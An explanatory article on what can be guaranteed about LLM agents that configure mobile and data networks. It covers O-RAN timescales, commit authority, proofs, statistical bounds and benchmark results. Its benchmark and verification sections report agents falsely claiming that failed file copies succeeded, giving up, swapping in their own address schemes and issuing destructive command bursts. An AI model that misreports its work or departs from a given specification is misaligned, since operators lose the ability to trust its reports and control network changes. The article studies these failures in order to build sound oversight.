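# Reliability guarantees for LLM-driven network control

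## What does an LLM-driven controller do in a network?

LLM-driven network control is the use of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to configure and tune telecommunications networks. A mobile network has many settings that need regular adjustment, from the transmit power of each cell to the share of radio capacity that each group of customers receives. Network operators have long left part of this work to controllers, which observe the network and choose changes to it. Most controllers follow fixed rules, solve an optimisation problem or apply a machine-learned model. Since the early 2020s, operators and researchers have added LLM agents, programs in which an LLM reads data, plans, and calls other software over several steps.

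LLMs are appealing for network control because they handle language. Older controllers each cover one part of the network and take structured inputs, so the operator's engineers still translate business objectives into settings by hand, according to the history of the field in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). But a well-formed instruction can still be wrong. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 139 families of papers on language-driven network decisions, gives the example of an instruction that passes every format check but exceeds a quota that several services share. Businesses and emergency services depend on these networks, so it matters what can be guaranteed about LLM-driven control, and under which assumptions. The guarantees depend largely on where the LLM is placed and what it is allowed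 to do there.

### A factory's request

Suppose a factory steers its robots over an operator's 5G network. Commands have to arrive within, say, 20 milliseconds, and the operator wants to use as little electricity as possible. The two companies write the delay limit into a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract that sets measurable targets and often penalties for missing them. The quality of service (QoS) is the delay, throughput, loss and availability that the factory's traffic actually gets. The operator tracks these, along with figures such as energy use, as key performance indicators (KPIs).

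The factory gets a slice, which is a logical network with its own service targets, run on equipment shared with other customers. Each cell allocates radio capacity in units called physical resource blocks (PRBs). A block that carries robot commands normally cannot carry another customer's video at the same time, so guaranteeing service to the factory limits the capacity left for everyone else in the cell.

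An engineer, or the factory through a software interface, states the request as an intent, which specifies the desired outcome and lets the management system decide how to achieve it. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' association NGMN, distinguishes intents from goals. An agent derives short-lived goals from a lasting intent, such as "maintain 15 ms latency", and these goals change with the state of the network.

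### The parts of O-RAN and their timescales

The radio access network (RAN) links devices to the operator. O-RAN is an architecture that opens the RAN to third-party control software, and most research on LLM-driven radio control assumes it. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how O-RAN splits the base station into a radio unit at the cell site, a distributed unit that allocates PRBs among other tasks, and a centralised unit that manages connections.

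Two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs) sit above the base station. The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps and exchanges measurements and commands with the base station over the E2 interface. The non-real-time RIC is part of the operator's wider management system. It hosts applications called rApps and sends policies to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface.

| Loop | Period | Where the software runs | What it works from | Typical job |
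|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time | above 1 s | rApp on the non-real-time RIC | network-wide data and history | policies, long-term optimisation |
| Near-real-time | 10 ms to 1 s | xApp on the near-real-time RIC | recent measurements, policies from above | managing radio resources |
| Real-time | below 10 ms | distributed and centralised units | local radio data | control inside the base station |

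Third-party applications for the fastest loop, called dApps, are still a research proposal. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) states that a faster loop works on finer data from a smaller area. An rApp can use the history of many cells, whereas some fast algorithms need raw radio samples that the E2 interface does not deliver to the near-real-time RIC.

### From the sentence to the radio and back

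*Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source implementation of the whole path and a simulation of it for a 21-cell network. The design shows what would happen to the factory's request.

The intent enters at the management system, where an rApp passes it to an LLM together with a table of recent cell measurements. The LLM returns a policy, which is essentially a form. For the factory, it might specify the traffic class (factory control), the cells around the plant, high priority, a 30% share of PRBs, a delay target of 20 ms and a duration. A validator then checks that the format allows every entry. For instance, PRB shares must be between 10 and 70%, and delay targets between 5 and 100 ms. The validator cannot check whether the entries match what the factory asked for.

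The policy crosses A1 to an xApp, which adjusts the scheduler, the part of the base station that shares out PRBs. In the simulation the scheduler gives each traffic flow a weight proportional to 100 − β, where β is 50 for normal priority and 30 for high. Promoting the factory from normal to high therefore raises its weight from 50 to 70. After that the LLM has nothing more to do until somebody issues a new intent. Once a second the xApp reads the class's measured performance in each cell. It lowers β by 2 if the class misses its target and raises β by 2 if the class beats the target by 10%, and it never moves more than 10 away from the level that the policy set. (The simulation acts on priority alone. In the software testbed the xApp sets a quota of PRBs.)

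The controller then checks the result. On the testbed, the base station acknowledged an E2 command within a few milliseconds, but the first change in the measurements followed 1.25 to 1.88 seconds later, partly because traffic needs time to settle. The acknowledgement shows only that the base station accepted the setting, so the controller needs the later measurements to determine whether the robots' commands now arrive on time. If they don't, the loop has to start again.

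This policy format has no field for the energy part of the request, so another mechanism has to handle it. NGMN outlines a workflow in which a RAN optimisation agent proposes changes and a cross-domain agent resolves conflicts between it and a separate energy-management agent by trading off performance against energy consumption.

### Why the LLM mostly stays in the slow loop

An LLM produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), models of 30 to 70 billion parameters on a single high-end GPU take tens of milliseconds per token and 200 ms to several seconds per query. Retrieving data and calling tools adds to this time.

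Li and colleagues measured the delay between an intent and its enforcement, which is the sum of any waiting time, the model's interpretation of the intent, the A1 transfer and the E2 command. The median interpretation time was 0.286 to 2.35 seconds, depending on the model, while A1 took 15.5 to 19.1 ms and E2 took 2.4 to 3.1 ms, so the model accounts for nearly all of the delay. For a model placed directly in the near-real-time RIC, they define feasibility as φ = Pr(ℓ + δ ≤ 1 s), where ℓ is the model's response time and δ is the time for the E2 command. Qwen3.8-Flash never met the one-second limit, and GLM-5.3-Flash met it on 17.9% of calls. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a small LLM running on the researchers' own GPU both met it on at least 97.4% of calls.

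The last result means that the claim "LLMs are too slow for near-real-time control" now needs qualification, but it is still mostly true. One second is the upper limit for that loop, and no model in the comparison came close to the lower limit of 10 ms. The calls were also single translations with reasoning switched off or at a minimum, whereas an agent makes several calls in a row. The same paper cites round trips of 1 to 12 seconds for MX-AI, a multi-agent system that controls a real base station. Load adds further delay. In the *SoK* review, Li and colleagues describe a decision step that met a 10-second budget for every request when requests were sent one at a time, but for none once about five requests a second arrived and began to queue. They also found that 50 of the 139 families of papers claim to fit some control loop or time budget, but only four support the claim with a matching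 measurement.

In the 21-cell simulation, letting the LLMs set priorities for every cell each second did not clearly reduce SLA violations compared with having them translate the intent once and leaving the rest to the xApp. In five of 28 comparisons, violations clearly rose. This was one simulated network with one run per setting, so it is weak evidence that the two arrangements are equally good, but it gives no reason to have the LLM set priorities every second. However, waiting 5 seconds instead of 0.1 to apply a new intent raised violations for the affected traffic by 3.93 percentage points over the two seconds after the request.

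Most designs divide the work between the LLM and conventional software. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, the LLM runs about once a minute in the non-real-time RIC, and conventional software below it refines and executes its policies.

### Four roles for the LLM

In the factory example, the LLM sets policies for a conventional controller. The same model could do quite different jobs, and it would fail differently in each.

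An LLM-driven controller used as an adviser reads logs, tickets and configurations and gives engineers a diagnosis or a suggestion. Zhang and colleagues cite BiAn, which Alibaba Cloud uses in its production network to rank the devices most likely to have caused a failure and to explain the ranking. A wrong answer wastes time, but does further damage only if an engineer acts on it.

As a setter of policies or parameters, the LLM picks the targets and limits within which another controller works. If the LLM picks a wrong target, a conventional controller will still pursue it. A1gent, one of the systems that the RIC-timescales paper reviews, compiles an operator's goals into A1 policies and checks each action against fixed limits before sending it. The simulated framework of He and colleagues, which also takes this approach, used 8.83% less resource on average across three slices. That result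 is for the whole framework, including its planning, memory and safety checks, so it is weak evidence of the LLM's own contribution.

An LLM can also write configurations or code. The model's speed then hardly matters, since it writes the program once and the program runs many times. *xAppGen* (2026) used an LLM to write two anomaly-detection xApps and a slice scheduler, in three versions each, and ran them on a testbed within the sub-second limits of the near-real-time loop. ALLSTaR works on a shorter timescale, generating scheduler code and comparing its execution time with a budget of 400 microseconds. The danger is that a mistake in the code repeats on every cycle, faster than any engineer can follow.

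In the remaining role, direct actor, the LLM's output is the control command. LLM-xApp sets the resource proportions of slices through E2, and AgentRAN's agents issue control actions on a radio testbed. The model's delay and errors therefore affect the network almost directly. The demonstrations are small; Li and colleagues count between two and five connected devices in the real-radio systems they review.

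Zhang and colleagues find that the LLMs in production are mainly diagnostic assistants and agents that run approved maintenance procedures. LLMs that set objectives for controllers are still mostly found in benchmarks and prototypes.

### Proposing a change and executing it

An LLM's role describes what it produces, but not whether that output takes effect. Zhang and colleagues use three terms for this distinction. A *proposal artifact* is an output that a person or system can inspect, such as a draft configuration. *Commit authority* is the power to approve that output for the live network. *Governed execution* is the controlled process from approval to change, including the checks beforehand and the monitoring, reversal and record-keeping afterwards. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, make the same distinction by dividing write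 access into proposing and executing, so a system can be allowed to draft a change but not apply it.

The form that the LLM completes for the factory is a proposal, which means it has no effect until another component executes it. The operator could require an engineer to approve the policy first, or a program could reject it if it conflicts with the quotas of the other slices. The experiment by Li and colleagues has neither check. Any policy in the correct format takes effect, even a wrong one, and stays in force until the next intent for the same traffic. The LLM there has nearly full commit authority over scheduling priorities even though it only "sets policies", while an LLM that writes scheduler code for human review has none, although its output looks far more powerful.

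Systems differ in how much authority they give the LLM. Confucius, an agent framework with two years of production use and more than 60 applications, turns an engineer's intent into a sequence of existing procedures and verifies the sequence before any step that may change the network. OSS-GPT, an experimental design, asks a human to validate every operation that creates, updates or deletes part of a service. Zhang and colleagues, who review both, conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving LLM agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. Operators attach conditions each time they extend that authority.

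The separation matters for any guarantee because an operator can prove little about what an LLM will write next, but may be able to prove something about the component that decides whether the output reaches the network.

### Autonomy and adaptability

Zhang and colleagues distinguish autonomy from adaptivity in networks, using a framework of five axes, each with its own levels. People often conflate the two, and LLM agents make this easy to do because they can handle requests that nobody anticipated.

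| Axis | What it describes | Rungs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | how the system forms decisions | D0 reactive rules; D1 explicit programs and optimisation; D2 learned policies; D3 planning over several steps |
| Adaptability | how its behaviour changes over time | A0 fixed; A1 adjustable by engineers; A2 periodic updates from data; A3 continuous self-adaptation |
| Knowledge | what it knows about the network | K0 raw measurements; K1 current state; K2 models of how a domain behaves; K3 outside sources and knowledge of its own limits |
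| Control delegation | who holds authority | C0 manual; C1 human approval of each action; C2 routine actions within guardrails; C3 broad action under constraints; C4 self-governing within a declared scope |
| Interface | how people and systems communicate with it | I0 device commands; I1 central tools; I2 intents; I3 conversation |

Autonomy here means control delegation, or how much the system may do without asking. Adaptability is how far its behaviour changes as traffic, equipment or objectives change. Zhang and colleagues place B4, the traffic-engineering controller for the private network between Google's data centres, at C2 for autonomy and A1 for adaptability. It reroutes traffic within a defined scope without approval for each action, but only engineers change how it makes decisions. C2 is the middle of the scale, and none of the LLM systems they profile scores higher. By contrast,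 a model that retrains itself every night but only sends recommendations to an engineer would score high on adaptability and at the bottom on autonomy.

LLM agents mostly resemble B4 on the adaptability axis. Confucius plans at D3 and acts at C2, but stays at A1 because people maintain the procedures it uses. Handling new requests flexibly counts as decision logic rather than adaptability, because the underlying system does not change from day to day. This makes reliability easier to establish, because test results for an unchanging system remain valid as long as the network resembles the one tested. A system that rewrites its own policies may need new evidence after each update.

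### Where operators stand

The industry usually uses a coarser scale, the six levels of network autonomy defined by TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. Level 0 is manual operation with some help in monitoring. At Level 1 the system carries out preset repetitive tasks, and at Level 2 it runs closed loops for some units under some conditions. Level 3 is conditional autonomy, in which machines assist with decisions but still rely on human oversight, according to a TM Forum text that Nokia distributes. At Level 4 the system makes decisions itself, within and across parts of the network, with minimal human intervention. Level 5 is full autonomy. The scale measures roughly what Zhang and colleagues call control delegation and leaves their other four axes largely implicit.

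NGMN said in August 2026 that most operators are at Level 2 or 3. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Level 4 certifications have grown faster. In November 2026, TM Forum's chief executive reported 53 certifications at 20 operators, up from 15 at six, with 87% of the certifications in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026).

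These numbers may be unreliable. An Accenture study that Fierce Network also cites put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's figures, and IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* found that 6% of operators reported Level 4. Much of the gap is probably because companies grade themselves. TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective and is revising it. Operators also reach Level 4 in specific domains, such as fault handling in a network operations centre, long before they reach it across the whole network.

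## What would a guarantee of reliable control consist of?

The autonomy levels that operators report show how much a system does without human approval. Zhang and colleagues call the degree of automation an unreliable proxy for whether an operator can trust a system to change the network. A guarantee has to be more specific. It consists of a property (what will hold), a scope (where and when it will hold), the assumptions it depends on, and a strength (how firmly the evidence supports it).

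In the factory example, the operator might guarantee that no slice's share of PRBs falls below its contracted minimum. The scope could be every policy the LLM sends to the cells around the plant. The guarantee assumes that the base stations apply the settings they acknowledge and that no other software changes the shares. Its strength could be that of a proof covering any output the LLM might produce. The factory cares more about whether its robots' commands arrive within 20 ms, but the operator may have only a month of measurements to support a guarantee about that.

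*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, ranks guarantees from strongest to weakest: proof, runtime assurance (safeguards that check actions while the system runs), probabilistic guarantees, partial guarantees and no guarantee. The survey finds that guarantees get weaker as the LLM moves closer to the fast control loop.

A decision's assumptions can also stop being true before it takes effect. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) treats a decision as an action together with its assumptions and dependencies. In the paper's example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the frequency bands on which a cell transmits. The decision passes its check because traffic is low. Before the carrier is switched off, another controller forecasts a surge and needs the same carrier. The first check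 is no longer valid, although neither controller has made a mistake.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

An output is *well formed* if it has the right format. The policy form described earlier accepts PRB shares between 10 and 70%, so a policy that gives the factory 60% is well formed. But if the operator has promised half of the cell's capacity to an ambulance service, executing that policy breaks a rule.

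A controller can follow every rule and still never settle on a stable allocation. Suppose the factory has a 20% share of network capacity and needs 30% to meet its delay target. Once a second, the controller adds 5 points if the latest measurement shows a miss and removes 5 points otherwise. The measurement is two seconds old, which is close to the lag that Li and colleagues found on their testbed. The controller therefore keeps adding capacity after the share reaches 30%, and later keeps removing it after the share drops below 30%. The share swings between 15% and 40% every ten seconds. Every value is within the permitted range, but the factory misses its delay target during part of each cycle.

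A system can also settle at the wrong value. If the LLM enters a delay target of 50 ms instead of 20 ms, the controller may hold the delay steady at 45 ms, and the robots' commands will keep arriving late. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) reports a milder case on a testbed with two competing agents. Its arbiter cut the swings in a shared capacity limit from 8.4 PRBs to 0.4, but the slice with the delay target met that target no more often than before. "Safe" can also have a narrow meaning. The "provably safe" arbiter in *xTRUCE* (Xia and Hu, 2026) puts physical limits and the operator's rules above performance targets, which it may relax.

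The last property is that the *intent is achieved*. This doesn't imply the other three, since a controller could meet the factory's target by taking capacity from the ambulances, and it is the hardest of the four to check. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents built on seven LLMs to copy a file to another site of a distributed storage service within 30 seconds. In 23 of 56 runs, the file did not arrive in time. The agents reported success in 21 of those 23 runs, and monitoring of the service's calls and health raised no alarm in 14. Checking the service's state once, when the agent reported, caught 22 of the 23 failures, but missed 9 of 16 when the task was to delete a file everywhere. The study used a storage service, not a mobile network, but a base station's acknowledgement can also fail to show whether the intent was achieved.

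### Proofs

Five kinds of evidence can support a claim about these properties: a proved invariant, a proof of convergence, a statistical bound, a test record and an audit trail.

An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every executed change, such as "the ambulance service has at least half of the capacity". If the condition holds at the start and a program rejects every change that would break it, the condition holds after any number of changes. The proof holds whatever the LLM proposes, but it assumes that every change goes through the check and has the effect that the program predicts. If an engineer makes a manual change that skips the check, the guarantee no longer holds. The condition itself also has to be right. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing".

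A proof of convergence shows that the system settles. The swinging controller above would settle with two fixes. If it waits three seconds after each change, it always sees the effect of the last change, and the share then moves only between 25 and 30%. If it also leaves the share alone until the delay is well below the target, the share stops at 30%. This argument holds only while measurements arrive in under three seconds, and congestion could delay them longer. Natanzi and Tang's convergence proof similarly requires the wait between changes to a setting to exceed the delay of the whole loop.

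Putting an LLM in the control loop adds the assumption that its error stays within a bound. Du and Chan reason that if this holds and the conventional controller tolerates disturbances, the system will stay near its target. Its distance from the target grows with the size of the LLM's error and the time between LLM calls. They call this a "design template, not a theorem", because somebody still has to establish both conditions for each system.

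Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic Agents*, point out that LLMs give no formal guarantee on numerical error or worst-case response time. They therefore pair the LLM with a conventional controller and rely on that controller for the guarantee. It repeatedly computes

new share = old share + K × (target throughput − measured throughput),

and the LLM adjusts only the gain, K. But the LLM can still break convergence this way. Suppose that each extra point of PRB share adds g units of throughput. Each step then multiplies the gap to the target by 1 − Kg, so the gap closes only if Kg is between 0 and 2. In one experiment the radio channel got worse and the LLM raised K in stages from 0.3 to 1.5. When a channel recovers, g rises, and a gain that suited the poor channel may be too high. A proof would need a limit on K that holds for the best channel, enforced by something other than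 the LLM.

### How reliable does each action have to be?

Operators often state availability in "nines". A year has 525,600 minutes, so availability of 99.999% ("five nines") allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime. Suppose an LLM sets a policy once a minute, as in the design by He and colleagues, and each wrong policy interrupts the service for one minute. The LLM can then set at most five wrong policies a year, or about 1 in 100,000, if nothing else fails. If the operator needs ten minutes to notice and undo each mistake, the limit is 1 in a million.

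Agents make this harder because they work in several steps. If a task requires ten independent steps to succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. To reach 99% for the task, each step needs about 99.9%. If the steps are not independent, the task still succeeds at least 90% of the time, because the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the ten separate failure probabilities. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 99% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes could do better.

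A *statistical bound* uses trials to limit the failure rate. Let p be the probability that an action fails. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The result is called the "rule of three" because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

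| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one action a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 7 months |

If a single trial fails, the operator needs more trials. Measuring a failure rate takes far more data than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples.

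Published bounds are usually much looser. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports on LLMs that translate text into a formal modelling language and correct their output until a checker accepts it. All 604 cases eventually passed, so the failure rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. This bound covers only whether the output is well formed, and it applies only to cases drawn from the same mix of prompts and four models.

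### Why network actions are seldom independent

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) models each LLM call as an independent trial to extrapolate from test results to sustained use. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), a typical justification for assuming independence is that demands are rare and the system effectively resets between them.

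Each action changes the load and settings that the next action has to deal with, because the network does not reset in between. A faulty sensor can distort every decision until somebody repairs it, and a model update can change behaviour in every cell on the same day.

LLM failures also cluster. Kim and colleagues tested three small models on variations of school mathematics problems. For each model, they found a problem in which a single value accounted for 81 to 86% of the failures. One model kept going wrong when a fraction in the question was 2/7. A random sample of all inputs still gives a valid bound for that mix of inputs, but a cell does not meet its inputs at random. If an unusual traffic pattern confuses the LLM and lasts for an hour, an LLM that acts once a minute may fail 60 times in a row. (Clustering does help testers who look for it. By concentrating on inputs that tend to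 cause failures, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer model runs for the same precision.)

Dependence between actions can make a large trial much less informative than it looks. Suppose every block of 100 consecutive actions succeeds or fails together. Then 300,000 actions amount to 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Running the controller in 300 cells at once would produce 300,000 actions in under 17 hours, but they would all come from the same software on the same day. Some statistical methods, including conformal risk control, weaken or replace the independence assumption, but they still require some link between past and future cases.

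### Test records and audit trails

A *test record* documents what happened in cases that engineers chose. It can reveal faults and show that a design works under the tested conditions, but it gives no failure rate, because the cases are not a random sample of real operation. The record is worthless if the test never exercised the real mechanism. Natanzi and Tang found that the standard version of OpenAirInterface, open-source software for 5G testbeds, acknowledged commands to change slices without acting on them, and returned random data as measurements. A researcher who trusted the acknowledgements would have recorded successes for changes that never happened. Natanzi and Tang had to write the enforcement themselves before they could test their arbiter.

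An *audit trail* lets engineers establish who or what authorised a past action, and sometimes helps them undo it, but it does not make the next action safer. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) proposes recording the accepted intent, the rules in force, the model version, the age of its data, and confirmation that the network applied the change. It also proposes giving an identifier to each action that might be retried, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and apply the change only once.

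Missing or false records invalidate an audit trail. Erman and colleagues treat a missing record as an assurance failure in itself, because a service can look healthy even after an agent has skipped a policy check. They have not yet validated their design, which assumes that nobody fabricates evidence. An agent's own report is a poor substitute for independent records, because agents in the file-copying experiment often wrongly reported success.

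### Promises about the service and about the agent

The SLA between the operator and the factory covers the service, regardless of what controls the network. On a quiet day, the operator may meet the SLA even if the agent gets every decision wrong, so a good SLA record is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The operator may also miss the SLA when the agent does everything right, for example if a digger cuts a cable.

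*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a language for agreements about agents themselves. Each term identifies an agent, any conditions that must hold first, and an objective, such as a maximum response time or a minimum accuracy. The language allows for uncertainty in the measurements and for drift, which can be measured by comparing the average over the last ten seconds with that over the ten seconds before.

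Jouneaux and Cabot give an example objective that the time until the agent produces its first token should average less than one second over ten messages. An agent that takes 0.5 seconds nine times and 5 seconds once meets this objective because its average is 0.95 seconds, but the 5-second response would be far too late for the near-real-time loop. Jouneaux and Cabot have only partly validated their approach, and they note that agents would ignore an agreement containing such an objective because it is not part of the standard protocol for communication between agents.

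An agreement about an agent would also need to cover more than response time. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) adds how much uncertainty is tolerable, how to measure the coverage of checks, how to divide the time budget between reasoning and tool calls, and how to limit costs when an agent retries or delegates work. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), an agent's contract defines a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct output. Declining to act or passing the case to a human can count as success, which would be reasonable for the agent but would not deliver the robots' commands.

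Orzechowski and colleagues connect the two kinds of promise by making the agent responsible for a state of the service. Before the agent starts, an operator sets a condition that a program can check, a deadline and a recovery procedure. A separate program observes the service and accepts the agent's report only if the condition held by the deadline. If the first attempt fails, the program can call the agent again or wait, but the missed deadline stays on record.

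In 112 file-copying runs with this arrangement, the program accepted 109 completions, and later observations contradicted none of them. The researchers still calculated an upper bound of 3.4% on the rate of false completions. The condition covered only the size of the copied file, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed. The program could reject false reports but could not make the service faster, and every first attempt missed its 30-second deadline in the half of the runs where the researchers slowed the transfer by 35 seconds.

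## How reliable are LLM agents at network tasks?

LLM agents can do many network tasks, but not yet reliably. In benchmarks published between December 2025 and August 2026, the best model completed 85% of configuration tasks on small networks, but only about a quarter of repairs on networks of up to 754 devices.

### Five benchmarks

Many older benchmarks compare a model's answer with a reference text. Executable benchmarks instead use a software copy of a network. In some tasks, the model changes the copy and a program checks how the network then behaves. In others, the model looks for a fault that the researchers planted.

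*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) had agents configure routers. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs with a benchmark called Cornetto. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduced NIKA, a benchmark for diagnosis, and *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) describes another.

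| Benchmark | Published | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetConfArena | August 2026 | the network passes every hidden test | 85.2% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| NetAgentBench | April 2026 | every required property holds once the network has settled | 24.0% (GPT-5) |
| Cornetto | April 2026 | the repair restores every broken requirement and breaks no other | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) |
| NIKA | December 2025 | the agent names the root cause | 55.3% (GPT-5) |
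| FaulT-Bench | August 2026 | an LLM judge accepts the diagnosis | 0.942 out of 1 on real faults with accurate tickets (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The tasks differ too much for the scores to be comparable. The scores also become outdated quickly. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are no longer current, and newer models would probably do better.

### Configuring routers

Liu and colleagues collected 96 configuration exercises from manuals, tutorials and community labs. They turned each one into a template and generated five versions with different addresses, device names and other parameters, for 480 tasks. Two DeepSeek models and two smaller Qwen models attempted every task with reasoning mode on and off, for 3,840 runs. The agent had 20 turns to read configurations, enter commands, check the results and submit. Hidden tests then checked the network's behaviour, for example whether traffic took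 the intended route.

Agents score much lower when a task counts as complete only if every test passes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off passed 91% of the tests on average but completed only 66% of the tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, completed 5 to 9%.

Agents were also unreliable at judging whether they had finished. In 12% of its runs, the best model got the network into a correct state but ran out of turns before submitting. About 4% of its submissions were wrong, compared with about half for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. The storage agents similarly reported success for files that had not arrived.

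Liu and colleagues found four recurring kinds of failure:

- **Missing knowledge.** An agent used a technique from one routing protocol in another, where it did not produce the required result.
- **Checking without acting.** An agent kept inspecting the network until it had too few turns left to finish.
- **Giving up.** After an error message, an agent submitted the task without configuring anything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this in 7.9% of runs with reasoning on and never with reasoning off, which helps explain why its success rate was lower with reasoning on (73.8%).
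- **Changing the specification.** An agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own scheme.

Changing the specification is probably the hardest of these for an engineer to spot, because the resulting configuration can be perfectly coherent.

A router can also accept a command that undoes earlier work. In one run, an agent added a routing rule that replaced one it had set a turn earlier, because both applied to the same connection. The router gave no error. The agent found the conflict when it checked the routes, then fixed it. More than half of the DeepSeek agents' actions were checks like this, while Qwen3-8B used far more of its actions to change settings.

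Twabi and colleagues model the network as a finite state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states. A command moves the network from a stable state to a pending one. Once the routers have exchanged information, the network reaches either a new stable state or an error state. If the network takes too long to settle, that also counts as an error. Scoring only settled states avoids penalising an agent for a disruption that would have passed by itself. The researchers prove that the same commands always receive the same score, assuming the network behaves deterministically and its diagnostic commands reveal everything the score depends on.

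The benchmark has only five tasks, each with a limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes. GPT-5 completed the basic task in 60% of runs, the two intermediate tasks in 13.3%, and the two expert tasks in 16.7%. The other three models almost never succeeded beyond the basic task. On tasks with OSPF, a routing protocol whose settings depend on one another, all four models satisfied about a quarter of the required properties and then began to undo their progress.

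Twabi and colleagues also count "meltdowns", such as entering the same command four times in a row or three destructive commands in a span of five. GPT-5 had the highest success rate and the highest meltdown rate, 38.7%. The researchers attribute this to its longer and more ambitious attempts. Llama-3.3 had a lower meltdown rate, but it usually stopped after three or four turns and succeeded in only 6.7% of runs.

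### How often does a repair break something else?

Cornetto measures reliability most directly. Protogeros and colleagues generated working configurations for networks of 20 to 754 devices, planted one to eight faults in each, and gave nine LLMs the faulty files and a list of the symptoms. Batfish, which calculates traffic paths from configuration files, then compared the repaired network with the original. The requirements cover which destinations each router can and cannot reach, which devices the traffic must pass through, and how many paths share the load.

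Two scores describe each repair. Let F be the number of broken requirements that the model restored, U the number it left broken, and R the number of working requirements that it broke. Then

fix score = F / (F + U + R) and regression rate = R / (F + U + R).

Suppose a fault breaks 90 requirements, and a model restores 60 of them but breaks 10 others. Its fix score is 60% and its regression rate is 10%.

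GPT-5.2 had the highest average fix score, 57.8%, with a regression rate of 8.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus restored less (44.2%) but also broke less (3.5%), and it produced a complete and clean repair almost as often as GPT-5.2, in 24.3% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest regression rate, 13.9%. These rates are averages, so 8.6% could mean slight damage in most repairs or severe damage in a few, and an operator can't read it as the chance that a repair does harm.

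The low success rates partly reflect the difficulty of the scenarios. The researchers' sampling method puts at least two faults in 150 of the 231 scenarios, and models tended to find some of them and stop. Performance also fell as networks grew. More importantly for agents, the models had to write the repair in a single pass, without testing it. Protogeros and colleagues argue for a loop in which a checker tests each proposal and the model revises it, but they did not evaluate one.

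The other benchmarks provide less evidence about side effects. NetConfArena tests for unwanted behaviour only if the task explicitly forbids it. An agent could therefore pass while cutting off part of the network that the task never mentioned, so the 85.2% may include some harmful configurations. NIKA does not test repairs. In FaulT-Bench, the proposed fixes for real faults averaged about 0.9 or higher out of 1, but the LLM judge graded them as text and nobody applied them.

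Twabi and colleagues test for a different side effect by running a successful agent's commands a second time. This matters because agents retry commands. In one example, the commands first tell a router to stop contacting its neighbours on all connections, then make an exception for one connection. This works on a new router, but on a live one it can briefly interrupt a connection that is already carrying traffic.

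### Finding faults, and finding faults that aren't there

Wang and colleagues divide diagnosis into three steps. On 150 incidents, GPT-5 detected a problem in 89.0%, located the faulty component in 68.7% and identified the root cause in 55.3%. When the researchers increased the average network size from 11 to 101 devices, detection stayed fairly stable, but the other two scores fell.

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of resource contention problems, such as overloaded equipment. In those cases it often gave a vague answer like "transient congestion". This would matter to the factory, because congestion is a likely reason for commands to reach its robots late.

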